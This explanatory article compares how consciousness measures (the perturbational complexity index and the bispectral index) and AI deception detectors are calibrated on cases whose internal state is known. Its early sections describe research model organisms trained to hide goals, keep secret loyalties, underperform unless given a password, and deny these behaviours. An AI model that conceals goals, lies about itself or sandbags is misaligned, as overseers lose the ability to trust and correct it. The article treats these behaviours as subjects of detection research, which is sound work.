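# Calibrating interpretability and deception-detection metrics on systems whose internal state is known

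## What it means to calibrate a metric on known cases

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing, and deception-detection researchers try to tell when an AI system states something it holds to be false. Both develop metrics, which are numbers meant to measure an internal state of the system. To calibrate a metric, researchers first apply it to systems whose internal state they already know, then use those readings to interpret readings from systems whose state is unknown. Thermometer makers do the same when they take readings in melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures are known.

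Doctors faced the problem of checking a measure of a hidden internal state before computer scientists did. Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes but never respond. The standard bedside examination looks for movements that go beyond reflex, such as following a command or tracking an object with the eyes. A conscious patient who is paralysed or no longer understands speech can fail it. Demertzi, Sitt and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Measuring states of pathological (un)consciousness* that about 15% of behaviourally unresponsive patients probably retain some conscious processing. An index computed from brain activity might identify these patients, but when it flags one, the doctor cannot ask that patient whether the index is right. Anaesthetists who rely on the bispectral index, a 0 to 100 score computed from forehead brain waves, have much the same problem during an operation.

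Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has a goal it conceals. Asking the model is of limited use, since a model with such a goal might deny it. The auditor can instead use a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input and returns a score for, say, lying. But to check that score, the auditor would already need to know whether the model was lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them.

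Consciousness researchers set the cut-off for the perturbational complexity index, a measure of how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, by testing it on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. The questions here are whether AI researchers should validate their metrics in the same way, whether models with deliberately implanted behaviours can serve as the known cases, and what the tests so far have found.

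### Reference cases and cut-offs

Calibration starts with a reference population, a set of cases that researchers already know to have or lack the state in question, independently of the metric under test. The rest of the calibration depends on the source of that knowledge. Demertzi and colleagues describe two options for consciousness. Researchers can use people who are able to report their own experience, which gives believable labels, but only of whether consciousness is present or absent. Or they can use brain-injured patients labelled by bedside examination. This risks circular reasoning, because doctors want a consciousness index for the very reason that the examination makes mistakes.

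Next, the researchers measure every case and choose a cut-off, the value at which they will declare the state present. In an invented example, a detector scores ten of a model's answers from 0 to 9. The five lies score 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the five honest answers score 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7.

| Flag scores of at least | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
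|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Sensitivity is the share of lies that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of honest answers that it does not flag. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and random guessing gives 0.5.

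Cut-offs of 3 and 5 have the same balanced accuracy but make different mistakes. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed lie is compared with a false alarm. It also depends on how common lies are, which balanced accuracy ignores by design. If a model tells 10 lies in 10,000 answers, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 100 honest answers. Even if it catches all 10 lies, about 10 in 11 alarms will be false.

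Researchers also use a measure that does not depend on any one cut-off, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The tutorial in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* explains that an uninformative test has an area of 0.5 and a perfect test has an area of 1. The area also equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. In the example, the lie scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. A detector can rank cases well and still be useless at the cut-off its users have chosen. With a cut-off of 10, the detector in the example would flag nothing and its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, but its AUROC would still be 0.84.

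The cut-off then needs testing on new cases, because the best cut-off for one sample partly reflects chance features of that sample. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) measured this effect for a depression questionnaire by drawing many simulated studies from one large pool of participants. Choosing and scoring the cut-off on the same people overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in studies of 100 people and 1.8 points in studies of 1,000.

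Users then apply the metric to target cases, whose internal state is unknown. They cannot recompute sensitivity and specificity on these cases, so they use the figures from the reference population and assume that the target cases resemble it closely enough.

### Models, probes and model organisms

A language model is a neural network, typically with billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training so that the network predicts text. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations are the closest thing a model has to a brain recording. Researchers with access to the model can copy all of them exactly, which no neurologist can do with a brain, but it is difficult to know what they mean.

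*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build a probe. Researchers run labelled texts through the model and save each token's activations, a list of numbers, from one layer near the middle. The simplest probe, a linear one, has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, averages the sums over all the tokens in the text, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until positive examples score high and negative ones low. The probe then flags any new text that scores above a threshold, or cut-off.

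Google uses probes on the public versions of Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues used separate prompts to train the probe, choose the cut-off and run the final tests, and the test prompts differed in kind from those used to choose the cut-off. They could label every prompt by reading it, whereas a labeller can't tell from a model's words alone whether it is lying about itself.

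Researchers sometimes use ordinary text to set the cut-off for lie detection. In *Did you lie?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set theirs so that each probe flagged 1% of the model's answers to everyday instructions, presuming those answers to be honest. Small details of this step can change a result substantially. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they found that the released code set the cut-off using the scores of single tokens, pooled across all the texts, whereas the written method called for one average score per text. Sensitivity fell to 73.2% when they followed the written method.

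Probes are white-box methods, which use a model's weights or activations. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, a second language model can read the transcript and judge whether the first one lied.

Researchers mostly create reference cases by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A model organism is a model that they have deliberately trained to have a specified behaviour so that they can study it. The term, borrowed from biology, comes from *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a research proposal from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One purpose it lists is finding out which techniques catch deception "when we know it exists". A speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compared the work to mouse studies, in which researchers create an example of a disease in the lab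 to understand it.

### What "known internal state" can mean

Researchers who say they know a model's internal state may mean they know its mechanism, its trained behaviour, or its beliefs and intentions. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

A network's mechanism is easiest to know when somebody has built it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. One of these programs computes, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far were "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks every "x", a later layer averages the marks, and each layer's result has its own reserved place in the activations. If an interpretability tool reports some other computation, the tool is wrong. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*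 that most weights and activations in such a network are zero, quite unlike those in a network that learned its task from data. They therefore trained 86 small, more natural-looking networks to follow known circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one function.

Nobody knows how to compile a chatbot this way, so for large models researchers settle for knowing what they trained the model to do. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or keeping a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained some copies on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess. The combinations of behaviour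 and training produced 56 models. For a metric that gives one reading per model, that is a small reference population, smaller than the samples of 100 that inflated the depression questionnaire's sensitivity.

To check that the training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had a language model score the replies. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than Llama did without the training. This is good evidence about the models' outputs, but many different internal processes could produce the same output. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues know what training they applied and what the models then did. That is only loosely the "ground truth about internal state" that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) attributes to auditing benchmarks of this sort.

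To calibrate a lie detector, researchers also need to know what the model believes, since Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement by a speaker who believes it to be false. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may be trying to mislead Alice, but they think it more likely has a conditioned response, more like an opossum playing dead than a poker player bluffing. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The models in one family underperform unless the prompt contains a password, but their makers had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging," which means underperforming deliberately.

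Cooney and colleagues count AuditBench among the sets whose makers did not try to check what the models believed. Sheshadri and colleagues still see some evidence of belief, because before being trained not to confess, their models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which suggests some awareness of it. This is reasonable evidence about the models at that stage, but weaker evidence of what the finished models believe when they deny the behaviour, and those denials are what a lie detector has to label.

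Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, show how much can hang on this. Two of their model organisms deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is a lie from one and the truth from the other, and no reader of the two denials could tell which is which. As a working rule, Hollinsworth and colleagues credit a model with a belief on any of three grounds:

- The text in front of the model clearly states the fact.
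- The model asserts the fact once they remove whatever was pressing it to say otherwise.
- The model did well on training that it could not have done well on without taking the fact in.

Inferring a belief from training is the most convenient of these methods for model organisms, but also the most prone to error. Smith and colleagues note that fine-tuning on invented documents sometimes fails to implant the intended belief, particularly when the belief is implausible.

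A more demanding check is whether the belief affects a model's behavior when nobody asks about it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then gave the models tasks such as translating into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models behaved consistently with the implanted belief in 78% of these cases, and the other in 60%. The researchers did not expect 100%, because a model can often answer acceptably without using the belief. They also acknowledge a circularity like the one that worries consciousness researchers. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so the reference population can include only lies that some method can already detect.

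Intention is even harder to establish. A model that says false things while playing a character may have no wish to mislead anyone, which is one reason Hollinsworth and colleagues leave intent aside and look only for statements that the model believes to be false. Even belief can shift with the prompt. Smith and colleagues instructed Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what the model believed, in which case it would be wrong to label its answers as lies. They take a model to have a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the model does. They allow that when several attributions predict equally well, there may be no ground truth about which belief the model has.

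## The perturbational complexity index and people who could report afterwards

Consciousness researchers can partly avoid the circularity that makes a model's lies hard to label. They can take a reading from someone who is asleep or anaesthetised, wait until that person can talk again, and ask what, if anything, they were experiencing. The reference population for the perturbational complexity index (PCI) depends on such reports.

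*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) bases the index on two features of experience. An experience is specific, since it differs from a vast number of others the person could have had, and unified, since it does not divide into independent parts. Casali's team reasoned that a brain can support such experiences only if its regions affect one another (integration) while also doing different things (differentiation). Most earlier measures tracked only one of these properties. For example, a measure of how widely activity spreads can mislead during a generalised epileptic seizure, when activity is widespread but the patient is unconscious.

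### From a magnetic pulse to a number

Researchers compute PCI in six steps:

1. They hold a coil against the scalp and pass a brief, strong current through it. The coil's magnetic field induces an electric field in a small area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and neurons there fire. This technique is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS).
2. About 60 electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) for the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse 150 to 250 times, about two seconds apart, and average the recordings so that activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out.
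3. Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the cortex. Software works backwards from the averaged signals to estimate the current at a large number of points on the cortex, known as sources.
4. A statistical test compares each source's current at each instant with its fluctuations before the pulse. The software writes a 1 where the current is significantly larger and a 0 everywhere else. This gives a matrix with one row per source and one column per instant.
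5. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that compress computer files, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the matrix.
6. The software divides that count by roughly the number of patterns in a random matrix with the same share of ones.

For a matrix with L cells, of which a proportion p are ones, and a pattern count of c, the result is

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H), where H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

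H is the source entropy, which equals 1 when half the cells are ones and approaches 0 when nearly all the cells are the same. A large random matrix scores about 1, and a very repetitive one scores close to 0.

The invented matrices below show how the pattern count works. Each has four sources and eight instants.

| Source | Local response | Uniform response | Varied response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
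| B | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 |
| D | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| Patterns | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The algorithm reads the rows as one string of 32 digits and makes a cut each time it reaches the end of a sequence that has not occurred earlier in the string. It cuts the local response into 0, 1, 10 and a run of 28 zeros, which counts as one pattern because each zero only repeats the one before. The uniform response becomes 0, 1, 1110, 0001 and a final stretch of 22 digits that copies what came earlier. The varied response has as many ones as the uniform response but much less repetition, so the algorithm cuts it into 0, 1, 10, 010, 0001, 1101, 010001, 01101, 01111 and 0.

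The division in step 6 gives sensible results only for large matrices, so this example uses 100 sources and 100 instants. In a local response, the first ten sources switch on together from instant 21 to instant 40 and the rest stay silent. The algorithm finds 6 patterns, and PCI is about 0.06. In a uniform response, all 100 sources switch on together from instant 21 to instant 70. The algorithm finds 5 patterns, and PCI is about 0.007. The local response scores low because most of the matrix is empty, and the uniform response because every row is the same.

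When a matrix is nearly empty, H is so small that dividing by it can inflate the score. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, set PCI to 0 whenever H was 0.08 or less. H is that low when about 1% of the cells or fewer are active, which chance alone could explain.

Both kinds of repetitive response occur in real brains. Casali's team stimulated a volunteer in dreamless sleep at two strengths. The weaker pulse produced a brief local response, and the stronger one set off a slow wave across much of the cortex. PCI was 0.21 and 0.23 in the two recordings, compared with 0.51 when the same person was awake. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) found the same contrast between two anaesthetics. The response to a pulse stayed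 near the coil under propofol but spread over the cortex as one uniform wave under xenon. Mean PCI was low in both cases, at 0.24 and 0.17.

### The first measurements

Casali's team computed PCI for 208 recording sessions in 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with severe brain injuries.

| State | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Dreamless sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
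| Midazolam, unresponsive | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Xenon, unresponsive | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, unresponsive | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, lightly sedated | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

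Patients in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show only reflexes. Minimally conscious patients show inconsistent but real signs of awareness, and patients who have emerged from that state can communicate again. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. The two in this study communicated by moving their eyes up and down.

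Healthy volunteers scored between 0.31 and 0.44 only in in-between states. The lightly sedated volunteers, who responded only when someone shouted their name or prodded them, fell in this gap, as did one volunteer who was drifting off to sleep (0.39). The gap was much smaller among patients, where the lowest reading from a minimally conscious patient was 0.32 and the highest from a vegetative patient was 0.31.

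The readings were fairly repeatable. Across 110 sessions with awake volunteers, the standard deviation was 0.05, even though the team varied the stimulation site and pulse strength, neither of which had a significant effect. Sarasso and colleagues later measured three separate groups of six awake volunteers and got means of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.48. Because these comparisons mix differences between people, sites and pulse strengths, they limit how unreliable the index can be but do not isolate how much one person's reading changes from day to day.

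The labels in the 2013 study were weaker than the readings. Its researchers gave volunteers anaesthetics until they stopped responding to shaking, then counted them as unconscious. They sorted the patients by bedside examination. An index that tracked the ability to respond rather than experience could have produced much the same results. One exception was a volunteer who scored 0.46 while asleep and unresponsive, and described a dream on waking. Casali called for further tests during dreaming and under the anaesthetic ketamine.

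### Dreaming, ketamine and delayed reports

People who are dreaming or under ketamine are valuable reference cases because they can be conscious while unresponsive, and can describe the experience afterwards. If a reference population contained only alert and deeply anaesthetised volunteers, an index of responsiveness would sort them perfectly. But it would miss the patients doctors most want to find, who are conscious but cannot respond.

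Sarasso and colleagues randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to propofol, xenon or ketamine, six to each, and gave each the drug until they were unresponsive. They measured PCI before and during anaesthesia and asked each volunteer about any experiences within minutes of recovery. All six who had received ketamine described long, vivid dreams that had a plot and were unrelated to their surroundings. Their PCI under the drug ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, not significantly different from their waking values. None of the other 12 described an experience, although one who had received xenon had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking. Their PCI under anaesthesia never exceeded 0.30.

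Ketamine also produced slow, high-amplitude brain waves, though far fewer than the other two drugs did. Doctors usually associate such waves with unconsciousness, but the ketamine group shows that PCI can stay high when they are present.

Delayed reports depend on memory, and Sarasso and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget a dream or invent one as they wake. They think forgetting is unlikely to explain their results, because the volunteers were healthy, had received a single drug and answered questions soon after recovery. They also think invention is unlikely, because the ketamine reports were detailed and the volunteers confirmed them an hour later. Four volunteers hallucinated as they woke and could distinguish this phase from the long dream before it.

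These arguments are more convincing for reports of experience than for reports of no experience. A person who describes an elaborate dream very probably had one, but someone who describes nothing may have either experienced nothing or forgotten the experience. The study describes the propofol and xenon result as "no conscious experience and/or no recall". Unresponsive people often do have experiences. Depending on the study, 6% to 53% of patients interviewed after general anaesthesia say they dreamt.

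A forgotten experience would also be hard to spot during calibration. Suppose a drug lowers PCI and stops memories from forming, but leaves some experience. The volunteer would wake and report no experience, the researchers would record "unconscious", and the low PCI would look correct when it was a miss. Midazolam, one of the drugs in PCI's reference population, is known for blocking new memories. Nobody has shown that such a miss occurred, but perfect agreement between PCI and delayed reports can't rule it out, because the labels themselves would be wrong.

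### The reference population of 150 people

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, assembled the population that set PCI's cut-off. It had 150 members, 102 of them healthy and 48 with brain injuries but able to communicate. Between them they provided 540 recordings in three kinds of state:

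- **Conscious and responsive.** These were awake healthy people, along with awake patients who had had a stroke, had locked-in syndrome or had emerged from a minimally conscious state.
- **Conscious but unresponsive.** These were healthy people who were dreaming or under ketamine, and who described an experience when they woke.
- **Unconscious.** These were healthy people in deep dreamless sleep or under midazolam, propofol or xenon, who did not respond at the time and described no experience when they woke.

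The best cut-off was 0.31, which separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones with 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Three years earlier, the highest value Casali's team recorded in an unconscious volunteer was also 0.31. A perfect score on 150 people doesn't rule out errors on the next 150, but no lie detector has done nearly as well on language models with well-verified beliefs.

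Researchers stimulate several places on the cortex and keep the highest PCI, which affects how well the cut-off applies to patients. Testing several sites makes sense for injured brains, because a pulse over dead tissue evokes no response and would make a conscious patient look unconscious. It also makes the test more lenient, since every extra site is another chance to exceed 0.31. Single recordings separate conscious and unconscious states slightly less cleanly. In a later analysis of 382 recordings from 108 healthy people, who were either awake or unconscious, PCI had an AUROC of 0.995.

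The make-up of the unconscious group matters more, because it included only people with healthy brains who were asleep or drugged. All the brain-injured people in the reference population were conscious. The population therefore shows that brain-injured people can score high when conscious, but it includes no one who was brain-injured, awake, free of anaesthetics and known to be unconscious. Doctors believe most vegetative patients are in that state, and it is hard to see how a researcher could collect such cases by asking people for reports.

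### Patients who could not report

Casarotto and colleagues then applied this fixed cut-off to 81 patients who could not communicate. PCI was above 0.31 in 36 of the 38 who were minimally conscious, a sensitivity of 94.7%. This is a fair test because a patient who sometimes follows a command or tracks an object is very probably conscious, regardless of their PCI.

The other 43 patients were in a vegetative state. The pulse evoked no significant response in 13 of them, 21 had low but measurable PCI values, and 9 had values as high as those of conscious people in the reference population. Either those nine were conscious and the bedside examination had missed it, or PCI gave nine false positives and its specificity in this group was 79%. The readings can't show which. Casarotto and colleagues conclude only that these patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness", which is weaker than claiming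 they were conscious during the test.

Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the procedure in Moscow with 24 new patients, using the same type of equipment and the same cut-off. The two researchers who computed PCI did not know the patients' diagnoses. PCI was above the cut-off in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients, one patient who had emerged from that state, and 4 of 11 vegetative patients. Those four scored no better on the bedside examination than the seven with low PCI, so their higher PCI did not simply reflect better bedside scores.

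The sensitivity of 92% is close to the original figure, and because the cut-off was fixed beforehand, the Moscow team could not fit it to their own data. The replication was not fully independent, because Silvia Casarotto, who had led the 2016 study, was one of the two researchers who computed PCI. The team also used fewer stimulation sites. Half of the patients received pulses at only one, which Sinitsyn and colleagues say may have made some readings too low.

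Across the two studies, 13 of 54 vegetative patients (24%) had high PCI. Demertzi and colleagues estimate that about 15% of unresponsive patients retain some conscious processing. With only 54 patients, the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also come from false positives, or from conscious patients whom other methods miss.

Other methods miss some minimally conscious patients. In *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues compared PCI with ordinary EEG, which records brain activity without a pulse. Some of their minimally conscious patients had EEGs dominated by slow waves, with very little of the faster alpha rhythm, a pattern more typical of the vegetative state. PCI was above the cut-off in all 39 patients with usable data. This supports probing the brain with a pulse, but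 it adds little to the estimate of PCI's sensitivity, because 28 of the 40 enrolled patients had already taken part in the 2016 study.

### A faster version and the index's clinical standing

PCI has stayed mostly in research hospitals, partly because it is laborious. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in their expert review, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, that it needs at least 60 EEG channels and a model of the cortical sources. They also recommend tracking the coil's position against the patient's anatomy throughout the session and averaging more than 100 pulses per site. Technicians also have to keep muscle twitches and the coil's click from contaminating the signal.

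A faster variant, PCI-ST, doesn't use a source model. It reduces the electrode signals to a few independent components, counts how many more state transitions (the "ST" in the name) each component makes between distinct signal levels after the pulse than before it, and sums the results. This takes less than a second per session, compared with about four and a half minutes for the original method.

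On the same 382 recordings from healthy people, PCI-ST had an AUROC of 0.998. Its sensitivity for minimally conscious patients was 91.9%, which fell to 89.8% with the 19 electrodes of a standard clinical EEG. The variant has its own scale and cut-off. Its developers calibrated it on similar healthy volunteers, so it has the same gap in its reference population.

Researchers have also begun to use the test sooner after injury. Nearly all the patients in the earlier studies had been injured weeks, months or years before. Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues (2026), in *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, used TMS with EEG on one critically ill patient and found possible signs of consciousness, although a battery of other assessments had indicated a vegetative state. A single case shows that the measurement is feasible in intensive care but provides very little evidence about its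 accuracy there, where sedatives and unstable body chemistry can also affect the EEG. Casarotto and colleagues had avoided patients in the acute phase for that reason.

Accuracy would matter a great deal in this setting, because families and doctors often decide within days whether to continue life support. Clinical guidelines mention PCI only as a possible aid to diagnosis, supported by limited evidence.

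### The readings that nobody has confirmed

No vegetative patient with high PCI in these studies confirmed the reading by later reporting an experience from the time of the test. Researchers have looked instead at who recovers. In the 2016 study, vegetative patients with high PCI were more likely than the others to regain signs of consciousness. One would expect this both if those patients had been conscious all along and if high PCI marks a less damaged brain, which is more likely to recover whether or not the patient was conscious during the test.

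The follow-up in Moscow is too small to help. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for seven patients, including three of the four vegetative patients with high PCI. All seven had high PCI, so there was no low-scoring group for comparison. One of the three vegetative patients had become minimally conscious and the other two had not improved. The one who improved was the only vegetative patient whose ordinary EEG was just mildly abnormal, which had already cast doubt on the diagnosis.

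Casali proposed a more direct check by measuring PCI in patients who appear vegetative but whose brain activity changes consistently when they are given spoken instructions. Such a response is evidence of consciousness that does not depend on PCI. Testing these patients could show whether PCI detects covert consciousness, but not how often it gives false positives, because a patient who fails to follow the instructions may be unconscious, or may be conscious but unable to hear, understand or concentrate.

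## Bispectral index readings in people known to be awake or anaesthetised

PCI is still mainly a research tool, but the bispectral index (BIS) has been in routine surgical use since the late 1990s. On the monitor's scale, 100 means awake and 0 means no detectable electrical activity in the cortex. The recommended range during general anaesthesia is 40 to 60. In a German review of such monitors, *Das prozessierte EEG zur personalisierten Dosierung von Anästhetika während Allgemeinanästhesie* (2023), Lersch, Zingg and colleagues count more than 3,000 publications on BIS, far more than on any competitor.

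The developers of BIS and PCI both calibrated their measures on people whose state they had established by other means. The errors BIS makes are therefore evidence about this method of calibration as well as about BIS itself.

### How the developers built the score

Casali's team designed PCI to fit a theory of experience, whereas Aspect Medical Systems built BIS from EEG recordings. The company looked for features that changed as people became anaesthetised, then combined them in the way that best matched its recordings. Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, describe the result as a weighted sum, trained and tested on data from patients under different kinds of anaesthesia. The company never published the full formula.

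Glass, Bloom and colleagues (1997) carried out the main calibration study, *Bispectral Analysis Measures Sedation and Memory*, on 72 healthy volunteers. Each received rising and falling doses of propofol, isoflurane, the sedative midazolam or the opioid painkiller alfentanil. At each dose an observer spoke to the volunteer, then tried stronger stimuli, such as shaking, until the volunteer responded. Volunteers who did not respond to speech counted as unconscious. Nobody on alfentanil became unconscious by this measure, so the researchers left that group out of the pooled analysis.

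Half the volunteers were unconscious at a BIS of 67, and 95% at a BIS of 50. BIS separated conscious from unconscious readings with an AUROC of 0.885 to 0.976, depending on the drug. These figures probably make BIS look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers scored the recordings with version 3.0 of the algorithm, which they had developed using samples of the same recordings.

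Even so, the study gives weak support to an upper limit of 60. Schuller and Ly (2025), in *Counting the waves*, point out that about 15% of participants on low doses still responded to a voice at BIS values between 50 and 60. Some volunteers were unresponsive at 75, while others were responsive at 51. Blokland and colleagues call the recommended range "quite arbitrarily chosen". Even if most well-anaesthetised patients score between 40 and 60, a patient with a score in that range may not be well anaesthetised.

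According to Schuller and Ly, researchers also typically calibrated BIS and its competitors without muscle relaxants. Many surgical patients receive these drugs, which paralyse them to keep them still during the operation but do not cause unconsciousness.

### What drives the number

For years, outsiders could only infer the formula from its results. For example, Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019) applied machine learning to monitor data from 5,427 patients in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*. In *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, Connor (2022) worked instead from the machine code of a dismantled monitor, running it on EEGs from 12 surgical patients and rewriting it in a readable language. The rewritten version's scores had a correlation of 0.997 with the original's and differed from them by a quarter of a point on average. A simplified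 64-line version, openibis, had a correlation of 0.94.

Schuller and Ly explain the main steps. The monitor splits the forehead signal into waves of different frequencies, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. It then calculates the power in several frequency bands, where power is proportional to the square of a wave's height, and takes the logarithm of three ratios:

| Name | Ratio of power | As propofol or an anaesthetic gas takes effect |
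|---|---|---|
| Beta ratio | 30–47 Hz to 11–20 Hz | Falls |
| Normalised gamma | 40–47 Hz to 0.5–47 Hz | Falls |
| Delta ratio | 0.5–4 Hz to 11–20 Hz | Rises |

The algorithm rescales the beta ratio and normalised gamma to make them comparable. If the beta ratio is lower, it determines the score. Otherwise, the algorithm blends them, giving normalised gamma more weight when the delta ratio is high.

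Very deep anaesthesia has its own rule. The EEG then goes flat for seconds at a time, a pattern called burst suppression. If SR is the percentage of the last 63 seconds during which the signal was flat, and SR is above 50, the ratios no longer matter and

BIS = 50 − SR / 2.

A completely flat EEG therefore scores 0. The full algorithm uses more than ten ratios and several timing rules, but these are its main parts.

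Bispectral analysis, which gave the index its name, measures how the timing of waves at different frequencies is related. Before the reconstruction, Blokland and colleagues listed it among the components of the index. Connor found that the score does not appear to depend on it.

The most important components of the bispectral index rely on the low-gamma band (roughly 30 to 47 Hz). That is a problem because forehead electrodes pick up electrical activity from muscle as well as the brain. In an awake person, even one lying still, muscle produces more than 90% of the power above 30 Hz. Anaesthetics relax these muscles, so power in this band falls as the person loses consciousness.

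### Awake volunteers on muscle relaxants

A muscle relaxant produces the same fall in an awake person. If muscle supplies 90% of the power above 30 Hz, paralysis leaves a tenth of that power. If nothing else changes, the beta ratio falls by log₁₀(10) = 1, or 10 decibels, without any change in the brain.

*Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, an article in an anaesthesia newsletter, describes how Messner and colleagues tested this on themselves in 2003. Three of them took suxamethonium, a short-acting muscle relaxant, with no anaesthetic. Their BIS fell from 96 or 97 to minimum values ranging from 9 to 64. The team did not record the raw EEG, so they could not show that it had stayed normal.

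In 2015, Schuller's team gave ten awake volunteers, all anaesthesia staff, the muscle relaxant suxamethonium and later rocuronium, which lasts longer. An inflated cuff kept the drugs out of one forearm, so the volunteers could answer questions with hand signals throughout. The team recorded from two models of BIS monitor and a conventional 22-channel EEG. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports a median BIS of 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium. The lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers' readings stayed below 60 for several minutes. The raw EEG did not change, except that it no longer showed traces of muscle and eye movement.

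Schuller's team later played the same recordings to a rival monitor and concluded, in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2023), that it, like BIS, needs muscle activity to give correct values in an awake person.

In the calibration volunteers, muscle tone and consciousness fell together, so a formula that partly tracked muscle tone could fit the data well. Testing more unparalysed volunteers would not have revealed this fault. Researchers needed a new kind of reference case, an awake person with no muscle tone. Similarly, they needed people who were dreaming to test whether PCI tracked consciousness or responsiveness.

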